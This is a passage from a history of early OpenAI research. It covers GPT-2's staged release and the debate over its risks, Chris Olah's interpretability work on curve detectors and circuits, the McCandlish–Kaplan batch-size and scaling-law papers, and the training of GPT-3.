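The smallest of these models scored significantly lower than the other two, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. Still, 19 of the largest model's 200 readers found its stories completely convincing, giving full marks on every question, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

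These scores are hard to interpret because the survey included no real article for comparison. Every story also continued the same opening sentence, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the results might differ for other subjects. The readers' comments are more revealing. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. One complained that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others noticed mistakes but excused them because the story sounded plausible overall.

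OpenAI cited the small difference in credibility between the two largest models as a reason to release the full model in November. That is a fair argument for the last step, but the bigger rise in credibility came between 355 and 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had already taken that step in August. If a laboratory compares each release only with the one before, the increases can add up to a large change without any single step looking large.

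Detection offered limited protection. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on a sample in which half the texts came from the model. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The company recommended combining detectors with human judgment and other signs of abuse, such as many accounts posting from one internet address.

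### Was the danger overstated?

Many researchers thought so. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described a popular theory that OpenAI had withheld the model for publicity, knowing that reporters would be eager to cover a dangerous AI. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that misuse was a legitimate concern, but argued that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and would hold up later research. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but left open what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI also had outside defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that researchers had to consider misuse before they published.

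The policy team's findings cannot prove or disprove the publicity theory, because it is a claim about motives. They do show that the publicity had a drawback, since the team blamed it for the talk of misuse on the forums.

The critics' best evidence was how quickly others built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that replication was feasible. Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because a determined attacker could now rebuild the model.

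The team replied that they had wanted to delay the model's release, and had never expected to keep it secret permanently. OpenAI had said in February that some researchers could reproduce it, and that a slower release would leave more time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, likewise describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. Some of that happened. The partners did their studies, and several other laboratories, including the Allen Institute for AI, held back their own large models while they examined the risks.

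The team did, however, lower its estimate of the danger, concluding that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". This supports the critics' view of the risk in 2019, but it doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, because in February nobody had the evidence that the team gathered over the next nine months. The critics could answer that releasing the model at once would have produced better evidence sooner, and done little harm if the danger was as small as they believed. The two sides disagree about who should bear the risk while its size is unknown.

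Some researchers still recommended staged release after the debate over GPT-2, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of how developers publish their models. The review also notes that useful research between stages takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The method also depends on keeping the unreleased model secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, and the model leaked 12 days later.

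## 2018–2020: Chris Olah's interpretability team

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, known as the Clarity team, from 2018 until he left in December 2020.

### From 3D printers to Google Brain

Olah is Canadian and has no degree. During his first year at university, Toronto police raided the home of a man he knew from a community technology workshop and mistook the man's hobby chemicals for explosives. Olah attended the hearings and later took a year off for the trial, where the man was found innocent. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview by Wiblin, gives 2009 as the year he dropped out. That must be too early, because the raid happened around the Toronto G20 summit in June 2010.

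In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 $100,000 to spend two years on their own projects. He worked on 3D printers for about a year, then switched to machine learning under the influence of Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks. He and Dario Amodei were friends before they worked on AI at Google. In 2012 or 2013 the two had dinner with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who told Olah that the printers didn't seem valuable but would teach him useful skills. Olah remembers Amodei as a graduate student at the time, although Amodei had finished his doctorate in 2011.

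After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, a senior engineer there, offered him an internship at Google Brain that lasted two years. Wiblin puts Olah's whole stay at four years, while Olah guessed five or six. IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah* gives 2014 to 2018, which supports Wiblin. Olah's own account also supports Wiblin, because the year he spent on 3D printing and the six months to a year he spent with Nielsen before joining leave little room for an earlier start.

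His best-known project at Google was DeepDream, in 2015. His colleague Alexander Mordvintsev had found that a program could gradually alter an image to make the neurons in one layer of a network respond more strongly. The results were hallucinatory pictures full of dogs and lurid colours, but they could also be informative. When the researchers produced an image of what the network took for a barbell, it had arms attached, so the network had apparently learned that arms were part of the object. Olah later regretted that the pictures became famous before anyone properly understood them.

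On his website, Olah describes Distill, the journal he co-founded, as focused on outstanding communication. He thought many fields were hard to enter because researchers had explained their ideas badly, a problem he called research debt. Wiblin dates the journal to 2018, but it was already publishing in 2017. Olah wrote the 2018 Distill paper *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with Satyanarayan, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and others. Carter and Schubert later worked with him at OpenAI.

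### The Clarity team

After a few years at Google, Olah had what he called a "very idiosyncratic" vision of interpretability research. He wanted to build a group around it and publish the group's work as it went along. According to 80,000 Hours, his manager and Dean were supportive, but all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. Olah moved to OpenAI to found the team. Dario Amodei, with whom he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was already there.

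The evidence for 2018 is mostly indirect and doesn't establish the month. IQ.wiki gives that year, which fits a four-year stay at Google from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the paper that set out the team's approach, also dates Olah's first attempts to explain neurons through their weights to 2018.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk on image-recognition networks, Olah named Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov as his teammates. He listed Carter among friends at other organisations, although "Zoom In", published that March, gives Carter's employer as OpenAI. Carter may have left between the paper's publication and the talk.

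Olah wrote most of "Zoom In" and advised on the research throughout. Goh discovered that networks use negative weights to make neurons more specialised. Cammarata traced larger circuits and did much of the detailed work on curves, while Schubert studied neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. Petrov and Carter helped build the software. Outsiders could join through a chat group. It had more than 300 members by the time of Olah's talk, though only about 20 were active.

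None of these five colleagues co-founded Anthropic, although Carter later joined its interpretability team. But several people who left for Anthropic knew the work. "Zoom In" thanks both Amodeis, Brown, McCandlish and Askell, though its acknowledgements section is long and a mention doesn't necessarily mean close involvement.

### How to read a network

Olah wanted to understand neural networks partly out of curiosity and partly for safety. In another 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he explained that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. A system might also do the right thing for the wrong reason, then behave differently when circumstances change.

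The team concentrated on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If the total is negative, it outputs zero:

output = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*).

Here *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the earlier neurons' outputs, *w*₁, *w*₂, … are their weights, and *b* is a constant. Training sets the weights and *b*. An earlier neuron excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative.

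Anyone with a copy of the network can look up its weights, but a weight of 0.3 between two neurons is meaningless unless they know what those neurons represent. Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. A reader has to know what the variables hold before the code makes sense, so the team began with the neurons.

For each neuron, a program starts with a noisy image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's output. The team called this technique, which had grown out of DeepDream, feature visualisation. Unlike a collection of photographs that the neuron responds to, it can separate features that usually appear together. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be responding to fur, snouts or whole heads, but everything in the artificial image is there because it raised the output. For one suspected dog-head neuron, the image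 combined a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly like a head.

The researchers then checked this interpretation against other evidence, such as training photographs, purpose-made drawings and rotated images, before examining the weights.

A neuron about halfway through InceptionV1 responds to cars. It takes input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights vary by position within its patch of the image, favouring windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In an invented example that leaves out the car body, a window at the top has a weight of 1.5, a wheel at the bottom has a weight of 2, and either part in the other's place has a weight of −1. If each part detector outputs 1 and *b* is −1, an upright car gives 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so the neuron outputs zero.

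### Checking the curve detectors

Curves were a good test case because researchers can draw them at any angle and size. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle. They did their most laborious work on one neuron, number 379 in its layer.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers set it to produce varied images. But an image that activates a neuron most strongly shows little about what activates it weakly. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. The four groups were curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off.

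When the neuron responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. Weak responses were a less reliable sign of one. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it were ones Cammarata had not labelled as curves. Because strong responses were so rare, most of the images he had labelled as curves produced a weak response or none.

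The researchers argued that strong responses should count for more, since they have more effect on the rest of the network. They multiplied the size of each response by how often it occurred. A response of 800 that occurs once in 1,000 cases then counts as much as a response of 8 that occurs once in 10. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total by this measure.

That is not a very high figure for a curve detector. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and a further visualisation revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had passed over. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The explanation is plausible, but the visualisation relied on the same network that the human labels were supposed to check.

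Drawn curves gave clearer results, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average. Changes of colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew, as expected of a family of detectors for different angles. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could move the response by several standard deviations.

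The most demanding check was to build curve detectors by hand. The weights suggested that the network assembles a long curve from shorter ones, with positive weights along the curve's path and negative weights for curves facing the opposite way. Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to follow this pattern, without any training. The handmade neurons responded much like the learned ones, which was much stronger evidence for the explanation than pictures alone. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later reported the result in full.

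### Three claims about neural networks

Olah and colleagues generalised from cases like these to three claims, which they called speculative:

1. **Features.** The basic units of a neural network are features, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, though often a single neuron will do. People can study and understand these features.
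2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They modelled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong, and they accepted that some of theirs might be too.

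The third claim, universality, also had the least support in 2020. The team had found curve detectors in several well-known image networks and in one trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but called this evidence anecdotal. The approach could still work without universality, but if every network had its own set of features, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

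### Doubts at the time

Olah reported that the team had examined thousands of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons and understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. The team's striking examples were therefore not isolated. But the team was assessing its own understanding, and it understood a much smaller share of the neurons in the later layers, which are closer to the network's final classification of the image.

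Other researchers argued that image networks mostly match textures, or that neurons people can interpret matter less than those they can't. One of Olah's colleagues had once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". The team's best evidence against the texture argument was a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. The circuit has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and a later neuron that responds to either. This arrangement would not help a network that only matched fur. The team also tested its interpretations by editing the network. When the researchers removed a neuron for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

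Olah and colleagues admitted that neurons with several unrelated meanings were a more serious problem. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could represent 25 different relationships.

The car detector suggested how this happens. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The team called this superposition, and thought it let a network store more features than it has neurons. Later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition is compatible with the first claim, which allows a feature to be a combination of neurons. It is a bigger problem for the method, because researchers can go through neurons one at a time but don't know in advance which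 combinations to examine. In 2020 the team had no solution, but hoped to separate the mixed neurons or train networks without them.

Scale was the other large difficulty. Olah told Wiblin in 2021 that the biggest circuit the researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, and that GPT-3 had 3.5 million times as many. He pointed out that repeated patterns save a lot of work. For example, the curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, which made their circuit about 50 times simpler. He also suggested studying larger structures inside networks, or hiring a thousand people to audit the most important ones. A 50-fold saving would still leave a 70,000-fold gap, so his optimism depended on finding many more shortcuts. He knew of no case in which interpretability research had been used to fix a safety concern as well as find it.

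"Curve Circuits" came out on 30 January 2021, after Olah had left OpenAI. In March he and his former colleagues described neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. At Anthropic Olah turned to language models, and in 2025 the company's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, though only for particular prompts. Fortune (2026) still described him as interpretability research lead when he spoke alongside Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican presentation of the pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI.

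## 2018–2020: Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and the scaling laws

Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan came to OpenAI from theoretical physics. Between 2018 and early 2020 they worked out formulas for how neural networks improve as they get bigger and train for longer. They did this with Dario Amodei, on the safety team he had started.

### Two theoretical physicists

McCandlish studied mathematics and physics at Brandeis University, then earned a doctorate at Stanford, where he worked on quantum gravity. According to The Org, he also held a postdoctoral fellowship at Boston University, and at OpenAI he was a research lead on the AI safety team and built a group to study how machine learning scales. The usual date for his arrival at OpenAI is 2018, and a paper from that December supports it. According to a footnote, he did the work "as an OpenAI Fellow", so he began on a fellowship and probably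 became a research lead later.

Kaplan had been a professor at Johns Hopkins since 2012. In a 2025 Y Combinator talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he said he went into physics because his mother wrote science fiction and he wanted to know whether anyone could build a faster-than-light drive. He worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory, and grew bored with the slow progress. Friends kept telling him that AI was becoming important, but he doubted it because people had been working on AI for 50 years.

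In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic filmed among its co-founders, Amodei said he never explicitly pitched the field to Kaplan, but kept showing him results until Kaplan agreed. Kaplan apparently then helped recruit McCandlish. Another speaker, probably McCandlish, recalled a talk with Amodei from around that time, in which Amodei's goal was "to get Tom to come back". If that was McCandlish, Tom Brown was still at Google when McCandlish was deciding whether to join, and returned to OpenAI in 2018 at the earliest.

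Kaplan's exact position at OpenAI is less clear. His two main papers from the period list him at both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI, and on both he gave his university e-mail address, while his co-authors gave OpenAI ones. Lessie, a site of automatically generated profiles, lists him as a former research consultant, but other accounts call him a researcher. He never gave up the university post, and Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* still describes him as an associate professor there. He was most likely an outside researcher who worked with OpenAI alongside his professorship. "Consultant" is a reasonable description of that role, but Lessie is weak evidence that it was his actual title.

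The usual starting date for Kaplan, 2019, is also slightly late. The December 2018 paper lists OpenAI among his affiliations, and he guessed in *Building Anthropic* that he had been a professor for about six years when he started, which also points to 2018. But he said in June 2025 that he had worked on AI for about six years, which points to 2019. Perhaps he began helping in 2018 and spent much more time on the work from 2019.

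### How large a batch is useful

The 2018 paper dealt with a practical question about training. The gradient is the list of corrections that the training program calculates for a network's parameters. Computing it from all the training data at every step would take far too long, so the program estimates it from a sample, called a batch.

Many machines can share the work on one batch, so larger batches let a laboratory finish a training run sooner. Beyond a certain size, though, extra examples add almost nothing. In 2018 researchers mostly found that size by trial and error. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned well from batches of over a million observations, while image classifiers used thousands or tens of thousands of pictures, and little theory explained the difference.

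McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed to predict the useful batch size from a quantity they called the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is

*B*(simple) = tr(Σ) / |*G*|².

*G* is the true gradient, which all the data together would give, and |*G*|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Gradients from single examples vary around *G*, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances across all parameters. The ratio therefore compares noise with signal, and it is measured in examples.

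A hypothetical network has two parameters, with true gradients of 3 and 4, so |*G*|² is 9 + 16 = 25. If the variances are 1,000 and 1,500, tr(Σ) is 2,500 and the noise scale is 2,500 / 25 = 100.

The theory also predicts how much a single step achieves with a batch of size *B*, as a share of what a perfect gradient would achieve:

share = 1 / (1 + noise scale / *B*).

With a noise scale of 100, a batch of 10 examples gives 9% of the possible progress, a batch of 100 gives 50%, and a batch of 1,000 gives 91%. The first tenfold increase multiplies progress by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8. Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* that the network needs to reach a given standard:

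(*S* / *S*(min) − 1) × (*E* / *E*(min) − 1) = 1.

A laboratory that wants to train a model quickly can get close to the minimum number of steps by processing a huge number of examples, while one short of computing power can get close to the minimum number of examples by taking many more steps. At the "critical" batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

McCandlish and his co-authors admitted that their derivation made "many unfounded assumptions". The simple formula, for instance, treats the penalty as curving equally in every direction. The evidence for the theory is therefore mostly experimental. They trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the size of the training steps for each one, and compared the critical batch size they found with the noise scale. These are some of the results, averaged over training:

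| Task | Simple noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing and rebuilding pictures of house numbers | 2 | 40 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 900 | 200 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text, in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Dota 2, one player against one, in frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The prediction was good for text and photographs, but ten times too low for Dota 2 and 20 times too low for the house numbers. McCandlish and colleagues described it as right to within an order of magnitude, although the error for the house numbers was larger than that. Still, the critical batch sizes in the table differ by a factor of 75,000, so even a rough estimate saves a lot of searching. The estimate also takes almost no extra computation, because a program can compare the gradients before and after the machines pool them.

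The noise scale grew during training, because the true gradient shrinks as a network improves while the scatter stays about the same. In tests on language models, the noise scale depended on model size only because larger models reached better results and so ended up with a larger noise scale. This was encouraging for anyone who wanted to train a much bigger model, because more machines could usefully share the work as the model improved.

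### The scaling laws

Kaplan said the next project began with "the dumbest possible question". People in the 2010s were talking about big data, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. Other researchers had noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. He recalled that when AI researchers told him learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

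In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues answered these questions for language models. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research as equal contributors. Brown helped write the fast version of the model code, and Amodei guided the project throughout. These four of the paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic.

The team trained transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages, with 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion, and the amount of text from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. They also varied the network's shape, the batch size and the length of text the network could process at once. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps and processed about 130 billion tokens, so the model went through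 the full collection nearly six times.

For each model, they measured the loss, the average penalty per token on text the model had not trained on. They excluded embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens and their positions into numbers, from the parameter count. The trends looked much cleaner without them, though this choice mattered later.

The loss followed three power laws:

- Parameters: *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076
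- Data: *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095
- Compute: *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

The symbol ^ means "to the power of". *N*, *D* and *C* stand for parameters, tokens and compute as before, with *C* now in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Each law applies only when the other resources aren't limiting the model's performance. The compute law also assumes that the laboratory picks the best model size for its budget and uses small batches. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents show how quickly the loss falls.

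With ten times as many parameters, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so it drops by 16%. Ten times as much data cuts the loss by 20%, and ten times as much compute cuts it by 11%. The table applies the first law to four model sizes. Its last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
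|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.74 | 6% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

The last two rows are for models larger than any the team trained. Each row needs ten times the parameters of the one above to reach its lower loss, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

Other choices in the design of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter, as an older design called the LSTM matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones because it made less use of the earlier text. The transformers' loss on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on, was somewhat higher than on text like their training data, but the two improved in parallel.

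Joel Hestness and others had already related error to model and data size in 2017, in work that Kaplan and colleagues cited. Hestness's group had concluded that data must grow faster than the model, but Kaplan's found the opposite. Kaplan's group also added a set of formulas covering model size, data and compute together, over a very wide range.

They acknowledged that they had no theory of why the formulas worked. Kaplan has compared the formulas to thermodynamics, in which a gas with countless molecules obeys simple laws. In Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan*, he suggested that networks and datasets are so large that something like the law of large numbers applies. This is more an analogy than an explanation. Years later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, Amodei said of the smoothness of scaling, "We still don't know."

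Loss also doesn't directly measure usefulness, so a model that predicts text 16% better isn't necessarily 16% better at anything a person wants. Kaplan and his colleagues raised this themselves and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

### How to spend a computing budget

Training compute (*C*) is roughly 6 × model size (*N*) × amount of text (*D*), so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as *C*^0.73 and the amount of text as *C*^0.27. By this result, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times bigger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

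Most of the additional text could go into larger batches, and the team estimated the best batch size with the method from the 2018 paper. The number of training steps barely had to rise, so a laboratory could use a bigger budget to train a bigger model mainly by adding machines, without waiting much longer for the result.

They also advised training a larger model and stopping when its loss was still about 10% above its eventual minimum, instead of the usual practice of training a smaller one until it had almost stopped improving. They estimated that the larger model would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, despite having 2.7 times as many parameters. They summed up the advice by suggesting that "big models may be more important than big data".

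Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that this advice leaned too far towards size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best balance in three ways. They compared points along many training curves, trained models of different sizes on the same budget, and fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

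*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all well below 0.73. Size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate.

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: data |
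|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and took less compute to run. A direct comparison at this scale is stronger evidence than a fitted curve.

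Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a training run. Kaplan's team planned their runs for 130 billion tokens and used the losses along the way to judge shorter runs. But the learning rate is still high early in a long run, so a model checked then does worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point. This made short training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann's group also pointed out that many of the earlier models had under 100 million parameters, and that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

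Later work puts more weight on the embeddings that Kaplan's team left out of its parameter counts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to that choice, combined with the small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the smallest model has 5.2 million parameters by a fuller count but only 0.33 million by Kaplan's, while the largest has 902 million by the fuller count and 826 million by Kaplan's. Across this range, the models grow 174-fold by the fuller count but about 2,500-fold by Kaplan's, which would make the best model size seem to rise much too steeply with compute.

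*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the newer result, disputed the margins of error that Hoffmann's group had reported. But increasing model size and data in equal proportion remains the standard advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, and puts GPT-3 at only 1 to 2. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but many developers now deliberately go far beyond 20 because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Kaplan's team had mentioned that advantage of small models in an appendix.

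The two recommendations differ widely for GPT-3's training compute of roughly 3,650 petaflop-days. Kaplan's formula, extended to that amount, gives a model of 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, far too many by the later standard but fewer than Kaplan's formula gives.

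### The case for a much larger model

Kaplan and McCandlish plotted their scaling curves in 2019, before anyone at OpenAI had the Chinchilla result. The largest model in their study was about the size of GPT-2, and the trends showed no sign of levelling off at that size. Researchers could now estimate the benefit of a larger model in advance, rather than argue only that size had helped before. A model 100 times bigger would have a loss about 30% lower, provided that it had enough data and the trend continued.

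Kaplan told Y Combinator that the trends gave the team "a lot of conviction" that AI would keep improving predictably. He has also said that they helped inspire GPT-3. He was describing the importance of his own work years after it had succeeded, but the order of events supports his claim. He says the curves existed in 2019, and GPT-3 followed in May 2020.

In an Anthropic video, the founders gave two reasons why a safety team had made the case for building more powerful systems. They thought forecasting AI's progress would make other people take them, and safety, more seriously. They also wanted to train language models on human preferences, and the existing models weren't capable enough for that to work. Both reasons fit the team's earlier publications, but neither removes the tension with safety, because a formula that helps people prepare for stronger systems also helps laboratories build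 them.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that if a laboratory kept following their advice, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed, so the two laws could not both hold beyond that point. They put the point at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They speculated that a model of that scale might have learned everything it could reliably learn from text. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, so it was a serious test of whether the trend would hold.

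## 2019–2020: GPT-3 and the people who built it

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The scaling trend held over a range of compute 100 times larger than before, with the curves bending slightly at most. Dario Amodei led the project, and five of Anthropic's seven founders worked on it, as did Mann and Askell.

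### Dario Amodei's promotions

Amodei became OpenAI's research director in 2018, after two years on its small safety team. Lessie reproduces a first-person career summary, evidently Amodei's, that dates his promotion to vice president of research to December 2019. In it he calls himself one of two people who set OpenAI's research direction and wrote its annual research roadmap. OpenAI's farewell notice confirms that the other was Sutskever.

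It is unclear how Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever divided their work, except on GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Amodei with designing and leading the research. It describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling who advised five of the researchers.

On his website, Amodei says he led the development of both GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI described his role more modestly when he left, thanking him for "collaborating with the team" that built them. The list of contributions supports his claim about GPT-3. His claim about GPT-2 is more doubtful, because Alec Radford, who had developed the first GPT, seems to have been an equal partner.

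### Ten thousand chips

The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, that the project grew out of two separate efforts. Radford wanted to scale up his first GPT model. Amodei's safety researchers wanted to apply learning from human preferences to something richer than simulated robots, and needed a language model that people could talk to and correct. Radford collected more text while Amodei and the safety researchers trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2. Another of Amodei's teams worked on the scaling laws.

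In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 to overcome his doubts about Microsoft's planned investment. Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 V100s, then Nvidia's most powerful chips for training neural networks. Amodei wanted to train a single model on all of them at once. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a large number.

Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to scale up in smaller steps. Hao reports that the leadership sided with him because Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. She places Amodei's promotion to vice president soon afterwards, which fits a December 2019 date.

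The final training run may have used fewer chips than Hao says Amodei wanted. Brown and colleagues wrote that they trained their models on "part of" a Microsoft cluster of V100s. GPT-3 took roughly 3,650 petaflop-days of compute, compared with tens of petaflop-days for GPT-2. If each chip managed 30 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of its maximum, training would have taken 12 days on 10,000 chips or about seven weeks on 2,500.

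### What GPT-3 read

The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest could take in 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, at a time. It processed 3.2 million tokens per batch, a size the team chose with the help of the gradient noise scale from McCandlish and Kaplan's 2018 paper.

Mann and Radford collected and cleaned the text. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which contains a lot of junk. They trained a simple program to distinguish good documents, such as the pages in GPT-2's training data, from unfiltered ones. The program gave every page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether to keep the page. The rule they used works out to

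P(keep) = 1 / (2 − *s*)⁹.

The filter always kept a page with a perfect score. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, and one that scored 0.5 had a chance of under 3%. Even a page that scored zero got through about once in 500 times, so the filter kept some pages that looked unlike the model documents. Filtering and removing near-duplicates reduced the original 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

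They added four smaller collections and drew on the better ones more often:

| Source | Share of training text | Times read | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (an enlarged version of GPT-2's web pages) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

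For Common Crawl, 60% of 300 billion tokens is 180 billion, or 0.44 of the tokens available. The shares are rounded, so they add up to 101%, but rounding doesn't explain the figure for WebText2, whose 22% share would mean 3.5 readings instead of 2.9.

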